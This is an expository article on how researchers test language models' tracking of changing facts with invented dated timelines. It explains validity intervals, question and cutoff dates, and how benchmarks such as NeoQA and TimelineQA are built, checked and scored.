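# Testing whether language models track changing facts with invented timelines of events

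## Changing facts, question dates and cutoffs

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large amount of text how passages tend to continue. People look up facts with chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on these models. Many facts change over time, such as which club a footballer plays for or who holds a ministerial post, so the right answer can depend on when the question is asked. A model trained on twenty years of text has learned many answers that are no longer right.

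One way to test whether a model keeps track of changing facts is to use a synthetic timeline, an invented series of dated events with the facts that each event starts, changes or ends. Nobody could have read about these events before the tester wrote them. The tester can therefore give the model the record up to a chosen date, ask a question, and check the answer against what was true, or knowable, on that date.

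### Facts with a beginning and an end

Barack Obama was president of the United States from 20 January 2009 to 20 January 2017. That span is the fact's validity interval, the time during which it is true. Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025), in *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, write such a fact as five items: subject, relation, object, start date and end date. They then sort the periods one might ask about. The year 2011 is a correct context for the fact because it falls wholly inside Obama's interval, and 1998 is an incorrect one because it falls wholly outside. The year 2017 is "transitional" because the office changed hands that January. The day of the handover also needs a rule. Database designers commonly include the start date in the interval and exclude the end date, so that one holder's interval stops exactly where the next one starts.

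Once a successor takes over, the earlier name becomes a superseded value, meaning an answer that was once true but has since been replaced. Facts differ widely in how soon this happens. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2021) contrasts the capital of Alaska, which will very probably be the same in twenty years, with the state's governor, whom nobody can name that far ahead. A good model should be confident about the future capital but doubtful about who will be governor.

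Much of the later work builds on that paper. Many facts expire, but models were trained on text without dates, and Dhingra and colleagues expected this to cause two problems. The first was averaging, in which a model trained on text that places LeBron James at both the Cavaliers and the Lakers gives low confidence to both answers. The second was forgetting, since the web holds fewer documents about older periods. To measure these effects, they used dated entries in the public database Wikidata to build TempLAMA, a set of 50,310 fill-in-the-blank queries covering 2010 to 2020. For instance, the correct club for Cristiano Ronaldo is Real Madrid in 2012 and Juventus in 2019. A model trained on news without dates named Janet Yellen as head of the US Federal Reserve in 2019, while the same kind of model trained with the year in front of each text correctly named Jerome Powell. Over the whole set,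 adding the year raised scores modestly, from 26.6 to 28.2 on a 100-point scale of word overlap with the right answer. No version could supply the facts that changed after its training period.

*Time Awareness in Large Language Models* (Herel, Mikolov and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could date events to the day. Its TimeShift method puts different dates in front of a short description of a real event and records which date makes the description most probable to the model, settling the year first, then the month, then the day. The dataset holds more than 8,000 events from 2018 to 2024. The best model tested, Google's Gemma-2 27B, picked the right year for 55% of events and the exact date for about 2%. Ammar Khodja and colleagues found similarly uneven results for models of the same generation. Their five best models preferred a correct period to an incorrect one in 78% to 87% of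 comparisons, but the most consistent model got every comparison right for only 11% of facts.

These scores are now out of date, and they all measure what models recall from memory. None of them shows how a model uses dated documents in its prompt, as an assistant does when it reads someone's files or this week's news.

### Five dates

A question about a changing fact involves up to five dates, and much confusion in this field comes from running two of them together.

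The first pair is the date when an event happened and the date when someone reported it. Dhingra and colleagues used a news article's publication date as a stand-in for the date of the facts in it, and acknowledged that this was rough because articles also discuss past and future events. Only about 3.9% of the sentences in their news collection mentioned a year between 2010 and 2018. Databases that must be auditable store the two dates separately. If a man moves in August and registers his new address in December, the register is wrong for four months. An official would need the August date to work out where he lived in October, and the December date to work out what the register showed then.

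The question date is the date on which a question is supposed to be asked, and the answer must be correct as of that date. In Herel and colleagues' example, "Who is the US president?" has one answer on 9 November 2020 and another on 21 January 2021. A tester has to state the question date because a model otherwise uses a date of its own. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models openings such as "In 1960 there" and "In 2030 there", and recorded the year at which the next verb switched from past tense to present or future. On average, that year was within ten months of the end of the model's training data. Stating a different current year in the prompt succeeded 94.6% of the time in changing the year models gave when asked directly, but it moved the verbs' switching point in only 1.7% of cases. So stating a question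 date mostly works, but it may not completely override the model's own date.

Some services insert today's date into hidden instructions that precede the user's text, where the tester may not see it. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) varied only this date, on tasks where it should not matter. Accuracy moved by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and up to 14 on school mathematics, and no date was consistently better than another. In a test set in 2031, a hidden 2026 date is worse than noise because it conflicts with the question date. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues advise removing the hidden date where possible, or else fixing it and reporting it with the results.

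The evidence cutoff is the date after which the tester supplies no document or event, and the tester can change it freely. The training cutoff is the date after which the model's training data holds little or nothing. This date is imprecise. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* page lists two dates for Claude Sonnet 4.5, July 2025 for the training data and January 2025 for the point up to which its knowledge is most extensive and reliable. For a newer model, released in September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists June 2026 for both. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) found in *Dated Data* that a model's effective cutoff often lies far from the reported one and differs between the sources in its training data. *LLMLagBench* (2025) describes several partial cutoffs within a single model. When a test uses real events, this imprecision causes problems such as temporal leakage, where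 an answer draws on information from after the cutoff. It also complicates the use of a pretended cutoff, an earlier limit that a prompt tells the model to observe.

### Who runs the port?

A small invented case uses most of these dates. Reyl becomes director of a port on 3 March 2031. The port authority suspends Reyl on 10 June. Tarn becomes acting director on 12 June, and Reyl returns on 1 September. The evidence stops on 30 September. The tester gives a model this record and asks "Who runs the port?" with four different question dates.

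| Question date | Right answer | A likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2031 | Reyl | None that is obvious |
| 11 June 2031 | Nobody named in the record | Reyl, as the last person in charge, or Tarn, as the next |
| 1 July 2031 | Tarn, as acting director | Reyl, as the latest name in the record |
| 15 October 2031 | Reyl as of 30 September; unknown after that | Reyl, without qualification |

The question date of 11 June falls in a gap between two validity intervals, because Reyl's first spell ended with the suspension on 10 June and Tarn's had not begun. Nearly everywhere else, each appointment lasts until the next one, so a reader who assumes the same here will miss the gap. Someone, perhaps a deputy, was presumably in charge that day, but the record doesn't name that person and a model should not invent a name. If the question were "Who is the director?", the answer would be open to dispute,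 since a suspended director arguably still holds the title. A careful tester would avoid that wording or state in the record whether a suspended director keeps the title.

The question date of 15 October is after the evidence cutoff of 30 September. Reyl was back in charge on 1 September, and the record shows no change through the 30th. Reyl may well still hold the post two weeks later, but Reyl had already lost it once that year and the evidence doesn't cover October, so a model can properly give only the last known state, with its date. Even concluding that Reyl was still in charge on 30 September assumes that the record would include any change, which the tester can ensure in an invented timeline.

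The example also shows why one question is not enough. A program that always answered "Reyl" would be right on 1 May and look nearly right on 15 October.

Now suppose that the local newspaper reports the suspension only on 13 June. This doesn't change what was true on 11 June, but someone who had read every issue up to that morning would reasonably have answered "Reyl". Or suppose the tester moves the evidence cutoff back to 5 June and keeps the question date of 1 July. The right answer is then "Reyl, as of 5 June", although Tarn was running the port by July. Before marking answers, the tester has to decide whether to judge them by what was true on the question date or by what the available evidence supported.

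Questions about a timeline test several abilities, and a model can have one without another. The May and July questions require finding the state at a given date. Asking whether Tarn started before or after the suspension tests ordering, which requires only the sequence of events and no calendar arithmetic. Measuring duration does require arithmetic. If each change takes effect at the start of its day, Tarn ran the port for 81 days, and Reyl's two spells add up to at least 129 days by the end of September, since the second spell has no recorded end. A model must also recognise when the evidence given does not answer a question, and then deflect, which means saying so. A model that always deflects would pass the question about 11 June but fail the one about 1 July, so testers need both answerable and unanswerable questions.

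### Remembering and reading

If the port were real and its troubles had been in the news, the tester would learn little from a correct answer of "Tarn". A model can draw on parametric knowledge, which it remembers from training and stores in its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), or on contextual knowledge, which it reads in the prompt. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, notes that models often ignore the supplied text when it conflicts with what they learned in training. If the two sources agree, the answer is the same whichever one the model used. *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy* (2024) reports that models frequently gave the correct answer when the documents in front of them did not contain it, even though they had been instructed to decline.

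Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024) argue in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* that memory still confounds a test that alters a real fact in the text, since a model may understand the text and still answer wrongly from memory. They compared three versions of 50 very simple questions. With true statements as context, every model scored at or near the maximum. With the facts changed to false ones, GPT-3.5 scored below 70 out of 100, and so did GPT-4 under one of two prompts. With invented names in place of the real ones, all the models were nearly perfect again, which shows that they could read the sentences. A tester also cannot measure the effect of memory once and subtract it, because the phrasing of a question alone can change a model's reliance on memory by up to 80 percentage points, as Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) found in *Memory vs. Context?*.

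Inventing facts removes the remembered answer, but models may still reason less well about invented material than about familiar material. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took 100 Wikipedia introductions with 1,200 questions and made ten fictitious versions of each, with new names, numbers and dates but the same structure and, as far as possible, the same reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model they tested, scored 95.67% on the real versions and 92.30% on the fictitious ones. On questions about dates, ages and durations whose answers changed with the replacement, its accuracy fell by 6.7 points. In all nine models, only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers to reasoning questions matched the real fact, so reciting the real answers explains few of these errors. Familiar material seems to help a model reason in some other way, which the experiment does not identify.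 Accuracy also tended to be lowest when about half the names and numbers were real and half invented. A timeline that puts an invented director in a real port may therefore bring back the conflict with remembered facts that invention was meant to remove.

The remaining worry is contamination, which means that a model's training data contains the test questions or the facts that answer them. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also counts paraphrases, translations and discussions of the test items as contamination, and a search for matching strings will miss these. Newly invented events are uncontaminated, but that can change soon after publication. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that people quickly copy new benchmarks into code repositories, forums and derived datasets, from which later models learn. This applies to any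 published set of fictional news, including NeoQA (2025). Setting the port story in 2031 doesn't prevent contamination, because later models can be trained on the published story whatever dates its events carry.

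## How an invented timeline is written and checked

The port story is short enough to check by hand, but a benchmark (a fixed set of questions for comparing models) needs hundreds of events and thousands of questions. Its makers therefore automate most of the writing. A language model writes more readable news than an ordinary program, but it makes mistakes where the program would keep exact records. *NeoQA* (Glockner, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write 15 synthetic timelines of ten events each.

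### From one sentence to ten events

Each timeline starts from a seed summary, a single sentence describing a news event without naming anyone. The model listed 20 news genres, 20 kinds of event for each genre and ten summaries for each kind. Glockner and colleagues drew 15 of the resulting 4,000 summaries at random. One of the 15 describes a pop-up restaurant that sells fusion desserts. The wide range of genres keeps the model from writing very similar stories.

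The model expands the seed into an outline of the event, with a date and ten sentences that each state one fact. Given a second prompt, the model adds at most two sentences of detail after each of the ten, which brings most outlines to between 20 and 30 sentences. Given a third prompt, it compares the result with all earlier events in the timeline and corrects contradictions. Keeping to one fact per sentence lets the tester later supply or withhold a single fact.

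Next, the model picks out every new name in the outline, and a program looks each one up on Wikipedia. If the search finds a match, the model proposes other names until one has no match. The restaurant became Amber Glaze Delights, in the city of Alveris, and a food blogger who praised it became Selvia Renek. This step prevents the model being tested from answering from what it remembers about real people and places. It fails if the model writing the outline does not recognise a phrase as a name, and Glockner and colleagues accept that some real names may have slipped through. *LifeBench* (2026), a later collection of generated lives, does the opposite and uses a map service to confirm that the places in its events exist. That makes the journeys plausible but again mixes real names with invented ones, which a tester would rather avoid.

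Every name also gets an entry in a knowledge base, a structured store of facts. Renek's entry gives her date of birth, nationality, education and eye colour. After each event, the model adds a dated line about her part in it and updates any property the event changed. By the end she has eight lines, from praising a dessert on 15 March 2024 to writing about a certification scheme on 1 August. Before writing the next event, the model receives these entries and all the earlier outlines. Without them, it could more easily give Renek a different profession halfway through, or write a later event as if she had not already accused the restaurant of unethical sourcing.

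A model continuing a story about a food scandal may reproduce a real scandal from its training data, even if the names are invented. Another model that has memorized the same scandal could then guess what happens next. To reduce this risk, a program makes two random choices for each event. The model first proposes several next events, some good news and some bad, and the program picks one. The model then writes three versions of that event, only one of which can happen, and the program picks again. For example, after bloggers and customers questioned the restaurant's suppliers, the program passed over a continuation in which the restaurant suspended operations for an internal audit. Over ten events, these random choices should move the story away from any single real precedent.

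The second draw changes less than it might seem to, because its prompt asks for subtle changes and keeps the event's topic, date, scale and good or bad direction the same. The three versions therefore stay similar, and most of the divergence probably comes from the first draw. Glockner and colleagues acknowledge that some events may still resemble real ones by accident.

*SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) deliberately retells real facts. It takes connected facts from Wikidata and renames everything in them, so that Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent and Toronto becomes Metrovale. It also includes the same documents with the real names, and uses the difference between a model's two scores to measure how much the model gains from memory. This comparison only works if the two worlds have the same structure. NeoQA has no real-name version to compare with, so a disguised real event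 in it would raise scores by an unknown amount.

### Tying questions to sentences

People usually learn about events from news reports that leave things out, so Glockner and colleagues had GPT-4o turn the outlines into news articles. The articles were written in four editorial styles: progressive, conservative, objective and sensational. For each event, there were three selections of facts per style and one article per selection, which gives 12 articles per event and 1,800 in all. An average article covers about six of the roughly 21 facts in its event's outline. After drafting an article, the model removed claims that went beyond the selected facts, then added any selected facts that the draft had missed.

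The model writes the questions from the same outlines, separately from the articles. For each event and each pair of events in a timeline, it looks for two sentences it can combine into a question. The later event sets the question date. Some questions ask how much time passed between two happenings. Others are multi-hop questions, in which one sentence identifies a person or thing and the other gives a fact about it.

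Answering one multi-hop question requires information from two articles. The question is what the author of an investigative piece linked to the hashtag #SourcingScandal doubted about a new ethical certification programme. An article of 10 April identifies the author as Selvia Renek, and an article of 8 July reports that Renek doubted whether the programme's criteria were strong enough to deal with systemic problems. Another article of 8 July describes a caterer's worry that the programme would burden small businesses with audit costs, which makes one of the wrong answer options tempting.

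The tester has a list of the sentences behind each question and the sentences in each article, so a program can check whether a set of articles is enough to answer a question. If the program removes every article that identifies Renek as the author, the model should deflect instead of answering, even though the article about her doubts is still there. NeoQA's main task relies on this check. The model must answer if the articles are sufficient and deflect otherwise.

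Glockner and colleagues also altered the multi-hop questions to make them unanswerable from the articles, by adding either a false premise or a detail that the record neither supports nor contradicts. The final collection has 839 multi-hop questions and 5,831 altered versions, about seven for each original. The altered versions help show which small changes a model overlooks, but they are far from 5,831 independent tests. *FictionalQA* (2025), another set of model-written documents about invented events, had a similar problem. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) reports that many of the 7,500 questions in FictionalQA asked about the same fact in similar words, and merging them left 2,756.

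### What the checks removed

GPT-4o first wrote 2,639 answerable questions, and Glockner and colleagues discarded 1,122 of them, or 42.5%. The model had written each question with all the events so far in view, so a question might depend on facts outside the sentences it was supposed to rest on. To find such cases, the researchers gave the model only those sentences and discarded the 926 questions it failed to answer correctly. The other 196 were questions about lengths of time whose wording revealed the evidence. For example, one included the assumptions that a period began on 1 March 2027 and that a round of tests started on 1 October, then asked for a duration that depended on those dates.

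This self-answering filter does not separate faulty questions from hard ones. In 91% of the 926 failures, GPT-4o labeled the selected sentences insufficient. Many of those questions were probably defective, but in some the model may have missed a valid inference. In the other 9%, about 83 questions, it chose an answer other than the stored one, which could mean that the stored answer was wrong or that the reasoning was too difficult for the model. The human check came after the filter, so it does not show how many sound questions the filter discarded.

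Together, the two filters removed 30% of the multi-hop questions but 53% of those about lengths of time, which is unfortunate for a test of temporal reasoning. GPT-4o could answer the remaining questions when it had exactly the right sentences, so few of them require reasoning that was beyond a 2024 model. NeoQA can still be difficult for a stronger model, because the model has to find those sentences among many articles and notice when one is missing.

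The filter can also let through a faulty question if the model misreads a sentence in the same way when writing the question and when answering it. *ActMem* (2026), a benchmark of memory in chat assistants, addresses this by using Gemini 3.1 Pro to write its items and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to validate them. A second model is less likely to share the first one's mistakes, although it too may reject a valid question that it finds too hard. *FictionalQA* uses a single model but has it answer each question twice, once with the source document and once without, to find questions that can be answered without it.

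The articles needed a separate check because an article that omitted a selected fact or included an unselected one would make the tester wrong about which articles suffice. Glockner and colleagues used a smaller language model, trained to judge whether a text entails a statement, to compare every article with every outline sentence in its timeline, a total of 380,880 pairs. The model labeled 98.1% of the facts that articles were meant to contain as entailed. Of the facts that articles were meant to leave out, it labeled 92.2% as absent and 0.5% as present, and gave no usable verdict on 7.3%. When assembling the test, the researchers treated an article as containing or lacking a needed fact only where the plan and the model's label agreed.

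### What 94% agreement means

Finally, people checked 350 questions. Three annotators judged each one, and the majority agreed with the stored answer 94% of the time.

| Type of question | Number checked | Majority agreed with stored answer | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | 100 | 100% | 0.71 |
| Length of time | 50 | 98% | 0.55 |
| False premise | 100 | 93% | 0.39 |
| Unverifiable detail | 100 | 87% | 0.39 |
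| All | 350 | 94% | 0.52 |

Fleiss's kappa measures how far annotators agree with one another, after allowing for chance. It equals (*P* − *C*) / (1 − *C*), where *P* is the share of pairs of annotators who gave the same judgement and *C* is the share that would match if everyone answered at random in the same overall proportions. Kappa is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. The overall value of 0.516 means that agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect. If half the pairs would match by chance, for example, a kappa of 0.516 means that about 76% of pairs matched.

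A kappa of 0.516 is compatible with 94% because a majority vote hides disagreement. A two-to-one vote, in which only one of the three pairs of voters agrees, counts the same as a unanimous vote. Kappa also falls when nearly all the right answers belong to one category, because chance agreement is then high. This may partly explain the values of 0.39, since the right judgement on those questions was always that they had no answer.

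It doesn't explain why the majority failed to support the stored answer on 13 of the 100 questions with an unverifiable detail. For some of these questions, the stored answer is debatable. One asks what Renek doubted about the certification programme's ability to deal with exploitative labour practices. The evidence mentions only "systemic issues", so the question is supposed to have no answer, but a reasonable reader might count exploitative labour as a systemic issue.

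The annotators also had an easier task than the models, which may receive up to 120 articles in the main test. The annotators saw two relevant articles, or just two sentences for the altered questions, with a written argument for each proposed answer. Their verdicts show that most stored answers are right given the intended evidence, but not whether another article in the timeline contradicts that evidence or supports a second answer. Glockner and colleagues considered it impractical to have people check all the articles. They also did not check for remaining contradictions within the timelines or test whether the articles read like real news.

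### Timelines written by a program

Two years earlier, *TimelineQA* (Tan, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) avoided most of these checks by using a program to generate every event. The program produces lifelogs, which are dated records of what an imaginary person did. It first creates a persona with a birth date, education, jobs, family and hobbies. It then adds episodes, starting with major events such as marriages, followed by yearly trips, monthly pet grooming and daily meals. It selects events and their timing using probabilities that the user can change. Before adding an episode, it checks a list of exclusions, so that nobody has an annual dental check-up while travelling abroad. A template turns each episode into a sentence. The paper's 3,000 lifelogs contain 128 million entries in total, compared with 3,174 outline sentences in NeoQA.

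The program takes the answers from its own records, so no answer depends on someone interpreting a text correctly. It writes simple questions and their answers at the same time as the episode they are about. For harder questions, such as how many times someone took their children to an optician in 2010, it runs a query over the database of episodes.

The templates produce unnatural prose. On 9 January 2010, one of the imaginary people eats cereal for breakfast with twelve named companions. The next day's log reads "2010/01/10, I did some hiking on 2010/01/10." Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their templates offer little variety. The breakfast also shows that the program excludes only the oddities its authors anticipated.

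A more serious drawback of fixed wording is that a system hardly needs to read the text. Tan and colleagues turned the sentences back into database tables almost perfectly, using a simple pipeline that exploited how the program had generated the sentences. The questions were still hard for 2023 systems, but mainly because they required counting. Given the right records, the best system answered 59.0% of the harder questions correctly. Its accuracy fell from 85.1% with ten records or fewer to 4.3% with more than a thousand.

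An answer key that is "correct by construction" can also be incomplete. In one of Tan and colleagues' examples, the program uses a visit to a Japanese restaurant on 7 October to generate the question of when the person had Japanese food. If the person went again in November, the question has two right answers but the program has stored only one, so a model that gives the other date may be marked wrong. *PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by using a logic program to deduce every correct answer to each question about its invented communities.

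### Realism against certainty

Gong and colleagues also tried to get better prose by having a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, write the articles about their invented characters. They found factual errors in the results, so they went back to templates, and their articles contain lines such as "The job of David is a farmer." Gu and colleagues criticise such templates as too simple to test reasoning in realistic settings. *What Could the Agent See at 19:05?* (2026), which describes a method for generating invented office records, goes further, arguing that success in a contrived world is uninformative.

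A model that fails to track who holds a post through plainly worded records is unlikely to do better with newspaper prose. Success is harder to interpret, because real reports refer to people indirectly, omit dates and mix plans with events, and templates test little of this. Adding any of these features to the test gives the tester another chance to be wrong about the answer. For example, a program's database records whether Tarn was acting director of the port on 1 July. Once a model has rewritten that record as news, the answer depends on what the article implies, so someone has to check that the article still matches the record.

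In several later benchmarks, a program fixes the facts and a language model writes them up. EpBench, as *Beyond Fact Retrieval* (2025) describes it, draws a date, a place, a person and an action for each event, has a model turn them into chapters of a book, and then verifies the chapters. This gives a definite record of the facts and more natural text, but the model can still introduce the kind of error that Gong and colleagues found, so the result depends on how good the verification is. Other benchmarks use a ready-made world. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) takes its events from a computer strategy game and continues the game to learn the outcome of each forecast.

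In *EvolveScaler* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), people specify the rules of a situation, such as a household budget in which later entries can correct earlier ones. A language model then writes a program to implement those rules, and the program generates the events, the text and the answers. A program may run without errors and still break the rules, so Zhao and colleagues keep only programs that pass repeated runs and obey every stated constraint. Annotators found no errors in a random sample of 117 items, which is good evidence but still compatible with an error rate of up to about 2.5%. The wording varies little, with 2,784 phrasings for 928 types of event, an average of three each.

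This test is not easy for 2026 models, even though its wording is plain. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, gave fully correct answers 78.5% of the time on the shortest histories and 59.3% on the longest, which run to about 1,200 events. The median for 14 model configurations fell from 71.2% to 11.3% between the shortest and longest histories.

Timelines written by programs are also easier to replace once a benchmark is public and later models may train on it. Gong and colleagues generate a new world for each evaluation, and one with 100,000 characters takes about six minutes. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) uses invented events whose dates can be moved forward automatically. A new set of model-written timelines would need new filtering and human checks before its answers could be trusted as much. Glockner and colleagues instead released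 NeoQA in encrypted form, under a licence that forbids sharing altered versions. Encryption keeps the text away from programs that collect web pages for training, but the key is public, so a person could still choose to train on it.

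## Answering from what was known on the question date

NeoQA's main test treats each question as if it were asked just after the latest event it draws on. The model receives every article about events up to that date and none about later ones. For example, the question about Selvia Renek's doubts combines events of 10 April and 8 July 2024, so its question date is 8 July. The prompt includes articles about the dessert she praised in March and the scandal in April, but not those about the public forum on 10 July.

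The program then repeats the question after removing every article that contains one fact the answer depends on. One version of the Renek question lacks the articles that identify her as the author, and another lacks those that report her doubts. In both cases the model should deflect. The answer options and the order of the remaining articles stay the same. A model that picks whichever option sounds most like the articles may get the complete version right, but it will probably fail the other two.

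With complete evidence, a question comes with 83 articles on average, about eight of which contain a fact needed to answer it. The text averages roughly 28,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The articles are in random order, so a model can't use their position to tell which came first.

### Four types of question, seven options

Time-span and multi-hop questions have an answer when the evidence is complete and none when a needed article is missing.

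The altered multi-hop questions never have an answer. Some contain a false premise, and others have what Glockner and colleagues call uncertain specificity, an added detail that the articles neither confirm nor contradict.

| Type | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Time-span | How many days after the committee announced its public forum did the forum take place? | The number of days, or deflect if either date is missing |
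| Multi-hop | What did the author of the #SourcingScandal piece doubt about the certification programme? | Whether its criteria were strong enough, or deflect if a needed article is missing |
| False premise | What did that author doubt about the programme's cost? | Deflect, because her doubts were not about cost |
| Uncertain specificity | What did that author doubt about the programme's ability to deal with exploitative labour? | Deflect, because the articles mention only systemic problems |

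Every question has seven options: the right answer, five wrong answers that GPT-4o wrote to sound plausible, and a statement that the question is unanswerable. An altered question keeps the options of its original, so they still include the original's right answer, which is now wrong.

Multiple choice lets a program mark the answers without a second language model as judge. It also makes a question with two defensible readings less of a problem when the options fit only one of them. But Glockner and colleagues note that the explicit "unanswerable" option makes deflecting easier. People who use chat assistants rarely offer such an option, so the test may overstate how often a model would deflect in ordinary use.

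### Scoring answers and deflections

The twelve timelines used for testing yield 1,157 items with an answer and 4,802 without one. A program that always deflected would be right on 81% of them without reading anything. Glockner and colleagues therefore use the ADTScore (Answer Deflection Tradeoff Score), which is the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

ADTScore = 2 × *a* × *u* / (*a* + *u*)

Here *a* is the percentage of answerable items that the model answers correctly, and *u* is the percentage of unanswerable items on which it deflects. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower number. A model with 86% and 28% scores 2 × 86 × 28 / 114, or about 42, whereas the plain mean would be 57. A program that always deflects or never deflects scores 0.

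OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo achieved roughly those percentages. Glockner and colleagues tested it on a random sample of 499 items because of the cost. They ran the full test on seven smaller models from the Qwen2.5 and Phi3 families, which Alibaba and Microsoft released in 2024. The table gives the percentage of correct responses for each type of item and overall. "Complete" means the model had every article up to the question date, and "removed" means a needed fact was missing.

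| Model | Multi-hop, complete | Multi-hop, removed | Time-span, complete | Time-span, removed | False premise | Uncertain specificity | ADTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.4 | 41.7 | 67.3 | 62.1 | 38.6 | 26.7 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.3 | 44.9 | 66.0 | 41.0 | 42.8 | 32.7 | 51.6 |
| Phi3.5 MoE | 82.9 | 16.5 | 44.7 | 54.3 | 13.4 | 6.7 | 32.4 |
| Phi3 mini | 79.8 | 3.1 | 21.0 | 27.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 12.9 |
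| GPT-4 Turbo (sample) | 88 | 25.3 | 84 | 58 | 15 | 15 | 42.4 |
| Random choice | 14.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 |

Qwen2.5 32B had the best score of the models tested on the full set. GPT-4 Turbo was better than any of them at multi-hop questions with complete evidence, but it deflected on only 15% of false premises, about the rate expected from random choice. The sample contained roughly 105 false-premise items, so the margin of error is about 7 points either way, which is too small to change the finding that GPT-4 Turbo deflected poorly.

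*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes a similar tendency in earlier work on real documents, where large models answered when the evidence was insufficient, while small models abstained or erred even when it was sufficient. That description of small models doesn't fit those tested on NeoQA. Phi3 mini got 80% of the complete multi-hop questions right but scored below random choice because it almost never deflected on the others.

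Asking models to reason step by step before answering had mixed effects. Phi3 mini's score rose from 12.9 to 41.9 because it deflected far more often, but its accuracy on complete multi-hop questions fell from 79.8% to 53.8%. Qwen2.5 32B's score fell to 48.2 because it deflected less, although it answered slightly more questions correctly. The wording of the instructions also mattered. On three separate timelines used for choosing prompts, with no irrelevant articles, Phi3 mini scored from 16.9 to 52.0 depending on which of five prompts it received.

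More than half of the unanswerable items (2,500 of 4,802) are altered questions with all the articles in place. The ADTScore therefore depends as much on reading the question closely as on noticing that an article is missing. The two "removed" columns are more informative than the overall score for testing what a model could have known on the question date.

### Missing answers and missing links

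When the program removes an article from a multi-hop item, it may remove the answer or the link that identifies who the question is about. The models deflected most often when both were missing and least often when only the link was missing.

The mistakes also differed. When the answer was missing, the models gave one of the five wrong answers in 53% to 78% of their errors, depending on the model. When only the link was missing, they gave the original answer in 70% to 91% of their errors, as if the evidence were still complete.

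The Renek question suggests why. If the articles about her doubts are missing, no option closely matches what the remaining articles report about her and the programme. A model may then detect that the answer is missing, or it may choose a near match such as the caterer's worry about audit costs. If the articles about her authorship are missing, the prompt still contains a sentence about someone doubting the certification programme, and one option repeats it almost word for word. To detect the problem, the model has to check whether any article says that this person wrote the #SourcingScandal piece, and find that none does.

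In most of the models, questions answered correctly with complete evidence were more likely than the rest to get a wrong response when the link was missing or the question was altered. The association was modest, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.37, but it suggests that the models answered some complete questions correctly by matching the topic, without joining the two facts. The 79.4% for Qwen2.5 32B may therefore overstate its ability to combine articles.

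Missing evidence is easier to recognise when the remaining text has nothing to do with the question. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) compares several versions of a small classifier trained to judge whether evidence settles a scientific claim. Each version was trained on a different kind of example of insufficient evidence, and all were tested on 54 difficult cases that people had confirmed as insufficient. The version trained on placeholder text recognised none of these cases, and the one trained on randomly chosen irrelevant passages recognised 22%. Training on passages that nearly addressed the claim raised this to 69%. NeoQA's remaining articles come from the same story and mention the same people, so its questions with missing evidence resemble the difficult cases.

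An instruction to abstain may not solve this problem. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) cites work on small models in which such an instruction worked well when evidence was missing but not when the evidence was misleading. An article that answers most of the question resembles both cases, since part of the evidence is missing and the rest can mislead.

### What irrelevant articles do

In a separate experiment, Glockner and colleagues took 402 questions that each needed exactly two articles and added 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 irrelevant ones. They also removed one needed article at a time and included altered questions, producing 10,210 items. The irrelevant articles came from the same timeline and covered the same event or earlier ones, so they shared names and subjects with the needed articles.

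Every model scored best with no irrelevant articles, and the smallest models, Phi3 mini and Qwen2.5 7B, lost the most when these were added. Most of the decline came with the first 20 articles, and adding 60 more made little further difference, so the length of the prompt alone probably does not explain it. Having to pick the relevant articles out of similar ones seems to matter more.

The effect on missing links was especially clear in Qwen2.5 14B. When a needed fact was missing, it mostly deflected if there were no irrelevant articles, but often answered as if the link were still there if there were 80. When only one article remains, it is fairly obvious that nothing identifies the author. With 81 articles, a model has to search all the others before it can conclude that the identification is missing, and it may skip that search once it has found a plausible answer.

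When a service retrieves more documents for a model, it raises the chance of including the needed fact. But if the documents still lack that fact, the extra ones make this kind of model less likely to respond that it is missing.

### Is it wrong to guess correctly?

If the articles about Renek's authorship are missing and a model still answers that the author doubted whether the criteria were strong enough, NeoQA marks the answer as wrong, even though it is true in the story. This is arguably too strict, since people often find a good guess useful. Glockner and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers see such shortcuts as a benefit because they save reasoning steps.

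They reply that a guess undermines trust when it looks the same as a conclusion from the evidence. They add that the penalty is fairer with invented events than with real ones. In a test on real facts, a model may fill a gap with something it correctly remembers, and the tester cannot tell this from a guess. For that reason, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) does not treat a definite verdict as a clear error when the researchers have withheld the evidence. In NeoQA, no model could have learned who wrote the #SourcingScandal piece, so an answer without the link has to be a guess. Such guesses often succeed. Even with no articles, GPT-4 Turbo chose the right one of four options for 53.6% of a sample of multi-hop questions.

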